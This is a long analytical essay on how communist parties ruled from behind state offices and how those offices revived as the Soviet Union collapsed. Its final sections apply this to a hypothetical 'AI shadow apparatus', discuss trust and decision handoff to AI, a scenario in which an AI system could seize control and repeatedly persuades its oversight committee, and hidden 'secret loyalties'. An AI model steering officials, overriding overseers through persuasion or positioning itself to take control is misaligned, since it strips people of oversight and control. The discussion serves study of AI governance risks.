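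Angkar's rule in Cambodia was the nearest thing to covert rule in the history of the communist states, but it was only partly concealed. Cambodians knew that Angkar ruled them, because its local officials decided where they lived, what they ate and often whether they survived. They did not know what Angkar was or who led it.

Deng Xiaoping left the Politburo and the Central Committee at the 1987 party congress and kept only the chairmanship of the military commissions. The new Central Committee then decided confidentially that the leaders would still refer the most important questions to him. On 16 May 1989, with protesters occupying Tiananmen Square, General Secretary Zhao Ziyang told the visiting Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about this decision, and the Chinese media reported it.

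Zhao's remark caused trouble even though most people who followed Chinese politics had already assumed that Deng had the last word. The next day a group of intellectuals issued a declaration calling Deng an emperor without the title and citing Zhao's remark. Zhao later wrote that he had been trying to protect Deng from the charge of ruling improperly, but that Deng thought Zhao was shifting the blame onto him. Zhao lost his post within weeks, although the official charges were that he had supported the unrest and split the party.

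Žižek tells what seems to be a garbled version of this story, in which an unnamed official falls from power for revealing Deng's role to a foreign journalist. It's poor evidence of what happened, but Žižek makes the useful point that everybody knew the secret and the rule was only that nobody could officially state it. Such silence can still protect a ruler, because people who each privately believe that Deng is in charge may not know how many others would say so. After the general secretary has said it on the news, they can all demand that Deng resign.

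The table applies the scheme to all five cases.

| Case | The fact of rule | The method | The aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet party from 1920 | Open, and in the constitution from 1936 | Open in outline, secret in detail | Open in general, sometimes secret in particular |
| Chinese party since 1949 | Open | Largely secret, somewhat less so since 2014 | Open in general |
| East German communists, 1945–46 | Played down behind non-communist mayors | Secret | Officially a parliamentary republic; the real aim is disputed |
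| Cambodian party, April 1975 to September 1977 | Open for "the Organisation", secret for the party | Secret | Revolution in general terms, with false reasons for emptying the cities |
| Deng, November 1987 to May 1989 | An open secret that officials did not confirm | Secret, including the decision of 1987 | Open: economic reform under party rule |

In every case the rulers were more secretive about the method than about the fact of rule or their general aims.

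### Why a ruling party would admit it

Communist parties thought they could publicly justify ruling from behind state offices, though most people who rule from behind an office have no good justification to offer. According to Lenin, capitalism left most workers without the time or education to understand their own interests, so a politically conscious minority had to lead them. He made this argument to a British delegate named Tanner at a 1920 congress of foreign communist parties, and Stalin quoted the exchange six years later. A party that believes it has earned the right to lead has little reason to be embarrassed about leading, and may even want credit for it.

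The contrast between Deng and the party supports this explanation. In the late 1980s Chinese leaders freely stated that the party led the country, but treated Deng's final say as confidential. Their doctrine justified party rule, but it did not explain why a man who had left the Politburo should overrule its members.

But doctrine can't be the whole explanation. Ulbricht and Pol Pot also believed that a communist party should lead, and both hid its role when that suited them. The doctrine gave a party a way to justify its power openly, but did not require the party to admit that power.

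Another reason is that officials have to know whose orders count. A Soviet party secretary who telephoned a factory director needed the director to understand at once why he should listen. Even in 1920, 611,000 people would have had to keep the secret. Deng's case was different because only the top of the party had to know about his special position. The Central Committee that passed the 1987 decision had fewer than 300 members and alternates, and it kept the decision out of the press for a year and a half.

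The need for obedience explains why rulers of a large state can hardly pretend that nobody is ruling, but not why they would tell the truth about themselves. People who carry out orders need to recognise where the orders come from, but a name may be enough for that. In Cambodia, Angkar's officials obeyed orders even though the public did not know what Angkar was.

A ruler also has less to lose by admitting that it rules if nobody can act on the admission. Soviet voters could not choose another party, the courts could not overrule the Politburo, and the newspapers belonged to the party or the state. The German communists of 1945 were in a weaker position because they had competitors, three other powers occupied the rest of the country, and elections were coming. In October 1946 the Socialist Unity Party won under a fifth of the vote in Berlin, where the Social Democrats could still stand separately.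 It openly claimed the leading role after making sure it could not lose an election.

Lenin's pamphlet does not easily fit the simplest form of this explanation. He wrote it in the spring of 1920, only months after one hostile army had come close to Petrograd and another had reached Orel, about 370 kilometres from Moscow, so he had good reason to fear removal. But the generals fighting the Bolsheviks knew whom they were fighting, and concealment would not have held them off. Concealment is worthwhile against people who would resist if they knew who held power but do not yet know, and voters in Berlin in 1945 were closer to this position.

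Cambodia fits least well. By the summer of 1975 the party had no organised opponents inside the country and had abolished meaningful elections, yet it stayed hidden for two more years. Its leaders had long worked underground, they suspected Vietnamese agents and traitors in their own ranks, and they may have kept the habits that had brought them to power. A party that is secure by outside standards can therefore still hide if its leaders do not feel secure.

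The cases suggest that Communist parties openly admitted that they ruled because their doctrine made this respectable and they had little to fear from voters, courts or rival parties. Hiding their rule would also have been difficult because they had to direct a huge number of officials. There are too few cases, all from the same political tradition, to tell which of these reasons mattered most.

### An unwritten constitution or rule outside the law?

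Admitting that the party rules does not settle whether it rules lawfully. Two Chinese law professors have given opposite answers.

Jiang Shigong of Peking University argued in 2010 that scholars who read only China's written constitution will misunderstand how the country is governed. In his view China also has an unwritten constitution, which includes the party's charter and conventions such as having one person serve as general secretary, president and military chairman. He pointed out that the British constitution also works largely by convention. On this account the party's leadership is part of the constitution and so does not violate it. Lin places Jiang among the "political constitutional" theorists, who hold that the written text should not constrain the ruling party.

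Žižek quotes He Weifang, a Beijing law professor whom McGregor interviewed, as saying that the party "sits outside, and above the law". The professor complained that the party is not registered as an organisation, so it has no legal identity and cannot be sued.

The two agree on nearly all the facts. Both say the party's power does not come from the written constitution. They disagree about whether a practice of the powerful counts as constitutional law because it is long-standing.

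Jiang's comparison with Britain has some force, since British courts do not enforce conventions either. But British conventions bind the people who hold power. Prime ministers who lost the confidence of the House of Commons have resigned or called an election even when they wanted to stay. To show that the Chinese party's conventions amount to a constitution, one would want evidence that they constrain its leader in the same way.

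The evidence that an unwritten constitution restrains Chinese leaders is mixed. Hu Jintao handed over the party leadership and the military chairmanship together in 2012, although neither post had a constitutional term limit, so convention probably did restrain leaders for a time. In 2018 the congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency. Lin cites Shiu Sin Por, a former Hong Kong official, who defended the change because it put the presidency on the same footing as the other two top posts, which had no term limit. A convention that one person should hold all three posts was thus used to justify removing a written limit on one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unwritten constitution that restrains power.

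Lin accepts that Jiang's approach still describes present-day China but objects that it endorses whatever the party decides. That seems right. Jiang's theory describes who governs more accurately than the constitution's text does, and the amendment to Article 1, which now says that the party leads, brought the text a little closer to the theory. The amendment does not resolve He's complaint, because a citizen harmed by a party body still cannot sue the party.

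## What the state organs were for, and what happened when the party withdrew

When Soviet citizens proposed in 1977 that the Politburo make the laws itself, Brezhnev refused. He could have agreed, since nobody in the Supreme Soviet was in a position to object. Yet communist parties everywhere kept an assembly, a cabinet and a head of state alongside their own committees. Even Pol Pot's Cambodia had an assembly, although it seems to have met only once.

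### Four uses for a powerless office

Communist parties kept the state organs partly for legitimacy at home. The Bolsheviks had taken power in 1917 under the slogan "all power to the soviets", so closing the soviets would have meant disowning the revolution. In China the people's congresses also give citizens somewhere to complain. Perry (2007), in *Studying Chinese Politics*, discusses Andrew Nathan's argument that such "input institutions" let people pursue grievances without threatening the regime. Nathan had expected the Chinese government to fall after 1989 and wanted to explain why so many people accepted it. The congresses may have helped, but economic growth and censorship could also explain much of this acceptance. Perry gives more weight to methods of rule the party carried over from its revolution.

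The Chinese Communist Party doesn't need to pretend that the deputies of the National People's Congress are in charge. Zhao Leji chairs the Standing Committee, which acts for the Congress between its yearly sessions. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) began his review of the year by citing the leadership of the party's Central Committee.

State organs also gave the country legal standing abroad, because treaties, embassies and seats in the United Nations belong to states. Brezhnev signed the Helsinki Final Act under his party title, but on behalf of the Soviet Union. In February 1944 the Supreme Soviet gave the republics the right to conduct their own foreign relations. The republics hardly used this right, but it helped Stalin obtain separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus the following year. Moscow controlled their votes, along with the Soviet Union's own,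 for decades.

The need for trained administrators is the best supported of the four reasons. The CIA estimated in 1989 that the party apparatus employed up to 250,000 people nationwide, only 2,000 to 3,000 of them in the central departments in Moscow. They could supervise a planned economy but needed the ministries to run its factories, farms and railways.

Finally, a party that governs through ministries can blame them when something goes wrong, though this did not always work in the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1988) transcribes a discussion on 8 September 1988 about the division of work between party and state. Andrei Gromyko, the head of state, brought up the Aral Sea, which was drying up because planners had diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton. The leaders had examined the problem a few days earlier, and apparently nobody was at fault.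 Mikhail Gorbachev, the general secretary, said this was typical when nobody had defined the functions of party and state precisely: "There is no one to take responsibility!" The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, passed on ministers' complaint that the leadership criticised them for squandering investment while ordering one new building project after another.

Having two hierarchies made it easy to avoid blame but hard for the leaders to find out who had failed. It also did not protect the party for long, as the elections of 1989 showed.

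These uses help explain why leaders kept the state organs. The organs may have come about for other reasons, since the Bolsheviks inherited the soviets and most later communist states copied Soviet institutions.

### Do legislatures keep dictators in power?

Political scientists have tested some of these ideas on dictatorships in general. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007) analysed all the authoritarian rulers in power between 1946 and 1996. They argue that a ruler who needs cooperation or fears a rebellion can give possible opponents a stake in the ruler's survival by bringing them into a legislature with parties. They found that rulers with such legislatures lasted longer. Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, add that regimes with parties and legislatures were better at surviving a change of leader.

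It is hard to tell how much of this the legislature causes, because a ruler strong enough to organise a party and an assembly might have lasted anyway. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions help a ruler and his allies share power only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that a ruler who becomes much stronger than his allies abandons the institutions. Stalin's neglect of the Central Committee in his later years fits this well. In *Authoritarian institutions and regime survival*, Wright and Escribà-Folch examined parties and legislatures separately, using data on 108 countries, and concluded that legislatures make dictators more secure but parties can make them less secure. A party can protect its members' interests under a later democracy, so they have less to fear from democratisation.

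These studies provide little evidence about communist states in particular. Nearly all of those states had both a ruling party and a legislature, so researchers have no group of communist states without a legislature for comparison. The theory also fits the Soviet case poorly, because it is about winning over outsiders, and party officials chose the Supreme Soviet's deputies themselves.

More than 500 deputies in China's 2008–2012 congress headed companies. Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, measured what their seats were worth by comparing these companies with companies that had no seat, weighted to match them on finances before 2008. In a given year, a seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's return on assets (its profit relative to the value of what it owns) and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. Most of the gain seemed to come from the prestige of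 the position rather than influence over policy. A seat can therefore be a valuable reward for supporting the party even if the congress decides nothing.

### Influence of their own

The full Chinese congress has never rejected anything, according to the Yale researcher interviewed in Table.Briefings' *Changhao Wei* (2025). Its best-known show of dissent came in 1992, when about a third of the deputies did not support the Three Gorges dam, which went ahead. The smaller Standing Committee has occasionally refused to pass a bill. In April 1999 it fell one vote short of approving a bill to replace road charges with a fuel tax, but it passed the bill six months later.

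Delay is more common than refusal. In a later study, Truex found that about 48 per cent of Chinese laws missed the date set in the legislature's plans, and about 12 per cent took more than ten years to pass. But ministries that dislike a bill can also delay it, so the delays do not show that deputies have much power.

In *Two Sessions, Many Implications*, a discussion run by the National Committee on United States–China Relations, Truex said he would not call the congress a forum for debate, since 3,000 people have eight days to get through a hundred decisions. He did think it gave the public a channel for grievances. *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes modest growth in the congress's influence before Xi. Committees initiated some laws and held serious hearings, and individual deputies sometimes promoted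 their own policies, but little of this remains.

Chinese deputies therefore seem to have some influence on matters that the party leaves open. This cannot show what they would do if the party stopped giving instructions. Soviet deputies were in that position after 1988.

### 1988: the party cuts its own staff

Gorbachev wanted the soviets to govern and the party to stop running the economy. At the Politburo meeting of 8 September, Yegor Ligachev, a senior party secretary, admitted that the party had talked for decades about ending its guardianship of the soviets while increasing it. He had done the same as a regional party chief, when party committees tried to get as many economic departments as they could.

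This time the leaders cut the Central Committee's departments from twenty to nine. *The Disintegration of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (Ōgushi 2005) uses the party's archives to trace the cuts. Eight economic departments became one, with 128 professional staff. The central apparatus had 1,940 professionals and 1,275 support workers before the cuts and lost roughly 700 people in all, though the party's own figures differ.

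The party also created six commissions of Central Committee members, who had full-time jobs elsewhere and had to meet only once every three months. The Secretariat, which Ligachev had chaired, stopped meeting weekly. The CIA thought Gorbachev's most immediate purpose was to weaken the Secretariat. It noted that his August memorandum on the reorganisation had not mentioned the commissions, so opponents had little time to react. But rivalry with Ligachev was probably not the only motive, because Ligachev himself supported the memorandum in the Politburo, and most members wanted to relieve the party of economic work.

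The departments put 274 major questions to the Secretariat in 1987 but only 54 in 1989. The soviets were not ready to take over the work. Under the constitution, a local soviet's executive committee answered both to that soviet and to the executive body above it. Party officials had settled disagreements between the two. Once they stopped, Ōgushi found, soviets at different levels issued contradictory decisions, and officials could not tell which ones to obey.

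Some party staff moved to the state, but not many. In February 1989 Anatoly Lukyanov, a senior official of the Supreme Soviet, asked the Central Committee for nineteen of its workers, and days later for eight more. In July 1990 he told a party congress that party committees had stopped ruling and the soviets had been unable to take over, which left a "power vacuum". Anatoly Sobchak, the reformist chairman of Leningrad's city soviet, complained at the same session that the party was still interfering. Both may have been right, because a party committee that can no longer run a city can still obstruct those trying to run it.

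### 1989 and 1990: deputies who could refuse

In December 1988 the old Supreme Soviet approved a new legislature and electoral system. The CIA judged that this gave Gorbachev most of what he wanted. Voters would elect two-thirds of the 2,250 members of a Congress of People's Deputies, and the party, the trade unions and other organisations would choose the rest. The congress would then elect a smaller Supreme Soviet that would sit for several months a year.

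In the Soviet election of 26 March 1989, most districts had more than one candidate. Yuri Solovyov, the party chief of the Leningrad region, stood unopposed and still lost, because more than half the voters crossed out his name. Soviet voters had always had the right to do this, but for half a century it had never changed who won. Solovyov lost his party post that summer. The CIA called the elections a vote of no confidence in the apparatus.

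The new Supreme Soviet soon rejected several of Ryzhkov's ministerial nominees. The constitution had long given the legislature the final say over ministers, and by the refusal test it now had some real authority over them. Its members had won contested elections, they met for long enough to question the nominees, and the party leadership was no longer determined to punish them for voting no.

On 14 March 1990 the Congress of People's Deputies removed the party's leading role from Article 6. The new text allowed the party to help make policy alongside other parties and movements. The same law created the post of president of the Soviet Union, and the deputies elected Gorbachev to it the next day. That July the party filled the Politburo mainly with the republics' party leaders. Gorbachev was the only member who also held a high state office, so the overlap that had connected party decisions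 to the government was almost gone.

The president had wide formal powers but no network of officials in the provinces to carry out his decrees. Critics told Gorbachev to give up one of his two posts. Ōgushi argues that he needed to stay in the party, because the presidency was not yet working and the party still functioned to some extent as an administration.

### The republics claim their powers

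The fifteen republics had their own borders, governments and parliaments, but the party directed the republics from Moscow until 1988. In November 1988, Estonia's Supreme Soviet declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones. In early 1990 the republics held contested elections, after which their leaders had to answer to voters at home.

*The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States* (Hale 2005) explains that Russia's declaration of sovereignty did the most damage. On 12 June 1990 the Russian congress claimed the resources on its territory and put Russian law above Soviet law. Boris Yeltsin had become its chairman only two weeks earlier, on the third ballot, and could not have forced the declaration through alone. His conservative communist predecessor, Vitaly Vorotnikov, had proposed the first draft. Russia supplied oil and gas to the other republics far below market prices, so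 both Yeltsin's allies and conservative communists could gain support by demanding control of these resources.

Several republics had already declared sovereignty, but Russia contained more than half the Soviet population. Its government broke up the Soviet banking system and disputed the Union's ownership of property in Russia. This left Gorbachev with less money to win over restless republics and made his promises to them less believable. The Union eventually approved a budget for 1991, but its revenue forecasts proved meaningless, according to Solnick's *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (1996).

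The constitutions of 1924, 1936 and 1977 gave each republic the right to leave the Union freely, but no law set out a procedure. Lithuania declared independence on 11 March 1990. Three weeks later the Supreme Soviet passed a secession law that required a two-thirds vote of the whole electorate, a transition of up to five years and the final approval of the Union's deputies.

Lithuania's leaders said that the Soviet Union had annexed their country illegally in 1940 and that they were restoring a state that already existed, so they did not claim to be using the right to secede. Armenia was the only republic that tried to follow the 1990 secession procedure, and the Union dissolved before Armenia could finish. The secession clause made it harder for Moscow to call independence illegitimate in principle, but no republic left by the legal route.

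### August 1991 and after

On 19 August 1991 a group that included the vice-president, the premier and the heads of the army, the police and the KGB announced that they were taking over from Gorbachev. They acted partly out of fear of the Russian republic. The premier, Valentin Pavlov, later wrote that its government had been replacing the Soviet one on every question.

Yeltsin had won a direct election for president of Russia in June. He declared the takeover illegal, told local officials to follow Russian decrees and claimed command of the army and KGB units on Russian territory. Key units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the takeover collapsed within three days. But Hale points out that few of the disobedient officers put themselves fully under Yeltsin's orders. Their behaviour is better evidence that the Soviet government had lost control than that the Russian government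 was now in charge.

Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia on 23 August. Gorbachev resigned as general secretary the next day, and on 29 August the Soviet parliament suspended the party throughout the country. The party hardly resisted. By then, in Ōgushi's account, it had lost its administrative work and many of its members, and local organisations had spread its property across business ventures meant to raise money.

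Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, subject to a referendum on 1 December, in which over 90 per cent of voters approved it. Before the vote, Yeltsin's spokesman had threatened to reopen the question of Ukraine's borders if it left, which helped Ukraine's leaders campaign for independence. The Central Asian leaders still wanted a union, but on 8 December Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the Soviet Union no longer existed. They described themselves as founding signatories of the 1922 union treaty, so a document that had meant little in practice for decades gave them a legal basis for ending the Union.

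### Ready-made powers or a run on the bank?

Scholars disagree about how much the formal institutions contributed to this outcome. *Where Nation-States Come From* (Roeder 2007) argues that new states usually grow out of territories that already have their own government and official nation. *Peaceful versus Violent State Dismemberment* (Bunce 1999) makes a similar case by comparing the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. *Federalism in Eastern Europe* (Hughes 2017) describes how Soviet policy built up these territories by promoting local languages, literatures and symbols. If this account is right, a collapsing communist federation should break along the borders of its republics, and a communist state without such republics should stay in one piece.

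Solnick's explanation starts with the officials, whose behaviour he compares to a bank run. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings when they see others doing so and fear that the bank will fail. Similarly, Soviet officials seized the money, buildings and enterprises under their control once they saw that Moscow would not punish others for it. On this account, organisations with no territory or constitutional rights should also have collapsed.

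In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin argues that the party duplicated the state's administrative work but also held the federation together. When Gorbachev disabled the party's Secretariat, he brought the Union much closer to the voluntary federation described in its constitution.

The borders after communism support Roeder and Bunce. All fifteen states that replaced the Soviet Union had been Soviet republics, and the same pattern held in Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. Poland, Hungary and other communist states without republics kept their borders. A bank run alone would not explain why the Soviet Union split into its fifteen republics instead of, say, a hundred provinces.

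The timing supports Solnick's account, since the republics had held their formal rights for decades without using them. The collapse of the Komsomol, the party's youth organisation, also supports it, because the Komsomol had no right to secede. After its leaders let local branches manage their own money in 1987, the branches became almost completely separate financially, and some Komsomol ventures grew into large commercial businesses. By March 1991 the Lithuanian and Estonian organisations had closed or broken away.

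Russia doesn't fit well with any theory in which the institutions were ready-made. Unlike most other republics, it had long had no Communist Party, academy of sciences or KGB of its own. Bunce quotes Yeltsin complaining that the Russian parliament had only laws, and no army or KGB, to defend its sovereignty. Russia's leaders had to create new institutions and take over Soviet ones.

Hale argues that Russia's size and unity mattered more. In the 1990s the leaders of Russia's provinces defied Moscow in similar ways, and one newspaper estimated that up to 30 per cent of regional laws violated federal law in 2000. But 57 mostly Russian provinces could not act together as the single Russian republic had in the Soviet Union, and the country survived. The comparison persuasively explains why Russia was so dangerous to the Soviet Union, but it involves only two cases, and the later Russian government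 did not have to survive the loss of a ruling party.

The two explanations mostly answer different questions. The loss of central control explains why officials began to act for themselves around 1990, and the federal structure explains which of them could set up a state. If officials had only been using the institutions as cover, it would be hard to explain why the republics' borders mattered so much.

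### What an office needs to revive

Nominal legal powers revived only in bodies that also had trained staff, a territory, revenue and leaders who wanted to use those powers.

| Body | Staff and territory | Revenue | Willing leaders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet presidency, 1990–91 | Few officials outside Moscow | Depended on what the republics passed on | Yes | Lost control and disappeared |
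| Local soviets | Own territory, too few trained staff | Little of their own | Often | Could not replace the party committees |
| Russian republic | Largest territory, weak institutions that grew quickly | Took over banks and resources | Yes | Took over much of the Soviet state |
| Central Asian republics | Own territory and ministries | Relied on transfers from the Union | Not for full independence | Became independent after others ended the Union |

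Four kinds of case cannot prove a general rule, and such conditions are easier to see afterwards than to use for prediction. Still, the contrast between the Soviet presidency and the Russian republic is useful, because Yeltsin had more to govern with even though Gorbachev held the higher office. The Soviet ministries also kept their trained staff throughout party rule, whereas human offices might lose theirs if AI systems took over their work.

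### China after 1989

The Chinese party had given up even more economic control to local officials than the Soviet party had, but it did not lose control of the state. Solnick argues that this was because Beijing kept watching its officials and kept its reputation for punishing them. New forms of ownership, partly public and partly private, also made stealing the party's assets less attractive. This supports the bank-run explanation, because Chinese officials had less reason to think the party would lose control.

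However, the comparison does not rule out Bunce's explanation. China is not a federation, its regions have no right to secede, and over 90 per cent of its people belong to one ethnic group, so her argument also gives reason to expect China to stay together.

An episode in Beijing in May 1989 is more revealing, because it involved a national state organ and nobody was trying to secede. The cabinet had declared martial law in parts of the city. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress could annul unlawful cabinet orders. Hu Jiwei, a committee member and former head of the *People's Daily*, helped collect more than fifty members' signatures for an emergency meeting, though some of those named later denied agreeing to it. Many protesters hoped the committee's chairman, Wan Li, who was touring North America, would call the meeting. He flew back to Shanghai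 instead of Beijing, and on 27 May he publicly supported martial law. The meeting never took place, and Hu lost his seat the following year.

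## What an AI apparatus behind human offices would be

An AI shadow apparatus is a set of AI systems that in practice determine what human officeholders decide, while the officeholders keep their titles and sign the decisions. Communist parties controlled ministries and legislatures mainly through their power over party members' careers. AI systems cannot promote or dismiss anyone by themselves, but officials already use them to write rules and summarise evidence. An official who depends heavily on that help may end up approving whatever the system proposes.

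Most government use of AI falls outside this definition. Suppose a transport minister has to choose between repairing old bridges and building a motorway. If she asks an AI system to add up the costs and then decides for herself, the system is a tool. If it recommends the bridges but she often rejects its recommendations, it is an adviser. If her chief of staff has secretly instructed it to favour the motorway and she does as it recommends, the chief of staff is ruling from behind her office. She has an AI shadow apparatus only if she routinely adopts the system's choices and no human is dictating them.

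The minister might not be able to tell the last two cases apart, because she would see the same recommendation in both. Researchers call such a hidden instruction a secret loyalty.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft posted for comment in March, distinguishes two ways of handing power to AI. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to seize control and have to rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, humans keep the right to decide but in practice approve what the AI systems propose, or let the systems act without asking.

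Both handoffs happen on a small scale in everyday programming. A programmer makes a trust handoff by letting an AI system write most of a program when they would not notice a security flaw planted in it, and a decision handoff by accepting all its suggestions about how to organise the program, except obviously absurd ones.

Kokotajlo takes the large versions from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future. In the story's September 2027, thousands of copies of one AI system help run their company's network security and are designing their own successor. Executives and politicians still argue and give orders, and the system obeys, but it could probably take over if it tried. Decision handoff comes later. By July 2028, in one of the two endings, AI systems have negotiated a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the human oversight committee raises no objection. Its members had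 objected to earlier proposals, but the system had persuaded them each time that they were mistaken.

An AI shadow apparatus in a government would be a large decision handoff. Kokotajlo tests for such a handoff by asking whose mind an outsider should study to predict events, which applies the prediction test for real authority to AI. If a child king leaves the kingdom to a grand vizier, the king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. An AI system's "wishes" need only be the outcomes that its proposals consistently favour.

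Kokotajlo can imagine a decision handoff without a trust handoff if humans and other AI systems monitored the deciding systems closely enough, but thinks it unlikely. A trust handoff without a decision handoff is easier to picture. For example, an AI system could guard a ministry's computers, and be able to disable them, while officials made every decision themselves. Under communism, the party had both kinds of power over state organs, which approved what it proposed and could not have stopped it from removing them.

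Trustworthy AI systems might still be a bad choice for making decisions. Kokotajlo compares them to a candidate to run a charity who would never deceive the board or resist dismissal, but who has a different attitude to risk and would take the charity in a direction the board did not want. He expects most leaders of AI programmes to trust AI systems too early, while the risks are high, and to hand decisions over to them too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

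### Matters of degree

One reader who replied to the draft found both terms imprecise. Kokotajlo presents a scheme in which AI systems watch one another as a way to avoid trust handoff, but also lists a very similar scheme as a mild form of it. Employers run a similar risk, since a company's staff could destroy it if they all decided to, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had therefore handed the company over. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can show that a forecast of trust handoff by a certain date was wrong. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight people keep, and whether power is concentrated in one AI system or spread among competitors.

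Kokotajlo conceded that the comparison with employees was a problem and that the terms should be easier to measure, but did not accept that they were untestable.

The objection seems right about trust handoff, which depends on what AI systems could do in circumstances that have not arisen. Decision handoff is easier to check. A ministry could have officials write down their preferred option before they see the system's, then look at the cases where the two differed. If the system's option prevailed in 95 of 100 such cases, it would be reasonable to say the officials had handed over decisions in that field. At 60 it would be arguable. The count would show which way the ministry was moving, though it would not settle where to draw the line. It also would not distinguish officials who had yielded to a better argument from officials who had stopped thinking, so someone would have to read a sample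 of the cases.

Even if a president makes every decision personally, basing them all on an AI system's briefings becomes a decision handoff when the president has no other source good enough to contradict the briefings. The president is then in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. Presidents have long depended on briefings from intelligence agencies without those agencies running the country, partly because presidents also hear from diplomats, journalists and rival departments. If those other sources all used the same AI system, the handoff could happen without anyone noticing.

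### The party's methods and an AI system's

| Method | The party | AI systems | What humans would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Approved candidates before the state organ voted | Could screen applicants and rank them | Someone with the power to appoint who accepts the ranking |
| Discipline | Bound members to vote as instructed and could end their careers | Could report who had rejected a recommendation | Managers willing to punish those people |
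| Parallel departments | Had Central Committee departments covering each branch of government | Could put a copy in every office at little cost | Access to files, meetings and messages |
| Drafting | Approved texts that state organs later issued as their own | Could write the first version of most documents | Officials who change little and sign |
| Information | Kept personnel files and received local reports, but often knew less than the ministries | Could read far more than any official | Data, and a shortage of independent sources |

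AI systems would be strongest in handling information, where the party was weakest. The party's overworked personnel staff often knew too little to object to a minister's candidate, but an AI system could read every file. Its authority would come mainly from having more information than the official and from writing the text that the official signs.

The writer of a first draft chooses which options and reasons the reader sees. An official with an afternoon to review a 200-page regulation can correct some mistakes, but can hardly rebuild the argument or find an option the draft left out.

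AI systems lack several things that made party rule secure, unless humans supply them. They have no members in the legislature, no police and no public doctrine, like Lenin's, to explain why they should lead. They also lack the legal standing to hold office or sign treaties. Legal standing is probably the least important of these, because the Soviet party managed without it in its early years. The lack of police is more serious, because a cabinet can remove an AI system by cancelling a software contract, while no Supreme Soviet before 1989 could safely have tried to dismiss the Politburo.

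Humans might lend these things without meaning to. A department might require its staff to give written reasons when they reject the system's recommendation, but not when they accept it. Officials would then have to answer personally for rejecting good advice, but could blame the software if they accepted bad advice. Most would soon learn to accept. The rule would work like a mild form of party discipline, even though nobody had given the system power over careers.

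### AI in government and laboratories in 2026

Governments and AI companies have begun to hand over some of this work. No public evidence shows that AI systems rule any of them.

**The United States.** In December 2025 more than 100 Department of Transportation employees attended a demonstration of a version of Google's Gemini AI model for writing regulations. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Given a topic, the program produced something resembling a formal proposal, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation itself. Another came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review in 30 days and asked only that rules be "good enough".

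By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Some of the administration's technology officials doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

By September, Bridget Dooling, a specialist in administrative law at Ohio State University, was writing that AI-written regulations were no longer hypothetical. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, so a person who wanted to challenge a rule because AI wrote it would not know which one to challenge. American courts also presume that officials have done their work properly. Dooling thinks this presumption may have been acceptable when agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own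 rules, but that AI has completely undermined that assumption.

Official records may reveal little about how agencies use AI. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports National Archives guidance that exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from recordkeeping rules. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) objects that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their dealings with AI. Secrecy could also hurt the agencies. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to defend, and former officials quoted in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) warn that courts might overturn those decisions.

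All this is good evidence that officials are handing over drafting and that outsiders often cannot see where, but it is not evidence that Gemini sets transport policy. The administration was already committed to deregulation, and its political aims would still better predict which rules it will scrap than anything about the software. AI systems could more easily gain influence over definitions, deadlines and exceptions that senior officials have no time to consider.

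American agencies have to give reasons for their rules, and courts review those reasons. If officials decide on a rule first and then have software write the reasons, those reasons may reveal as little about the real decision as the Crimea decree did in 1954.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The announcement shows that a government can openly give an AI system a place beside its ministers, but not how much influence the system has, because ministers can ignore an adviser and cabinet discussions are private.

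In Albania, an AI system has the title and humans do the work behind it, which is the reverse of a shadow apparatus. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found in February that it was still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella has the face and voice of an actor, Anila Bisha, who is suing the government for using them without her consent.

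Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, although Diella's development was not among those tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee purchasing. On 17 November Rama presented a centralised procurement system in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Kokonozi (2026) reported the same day in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

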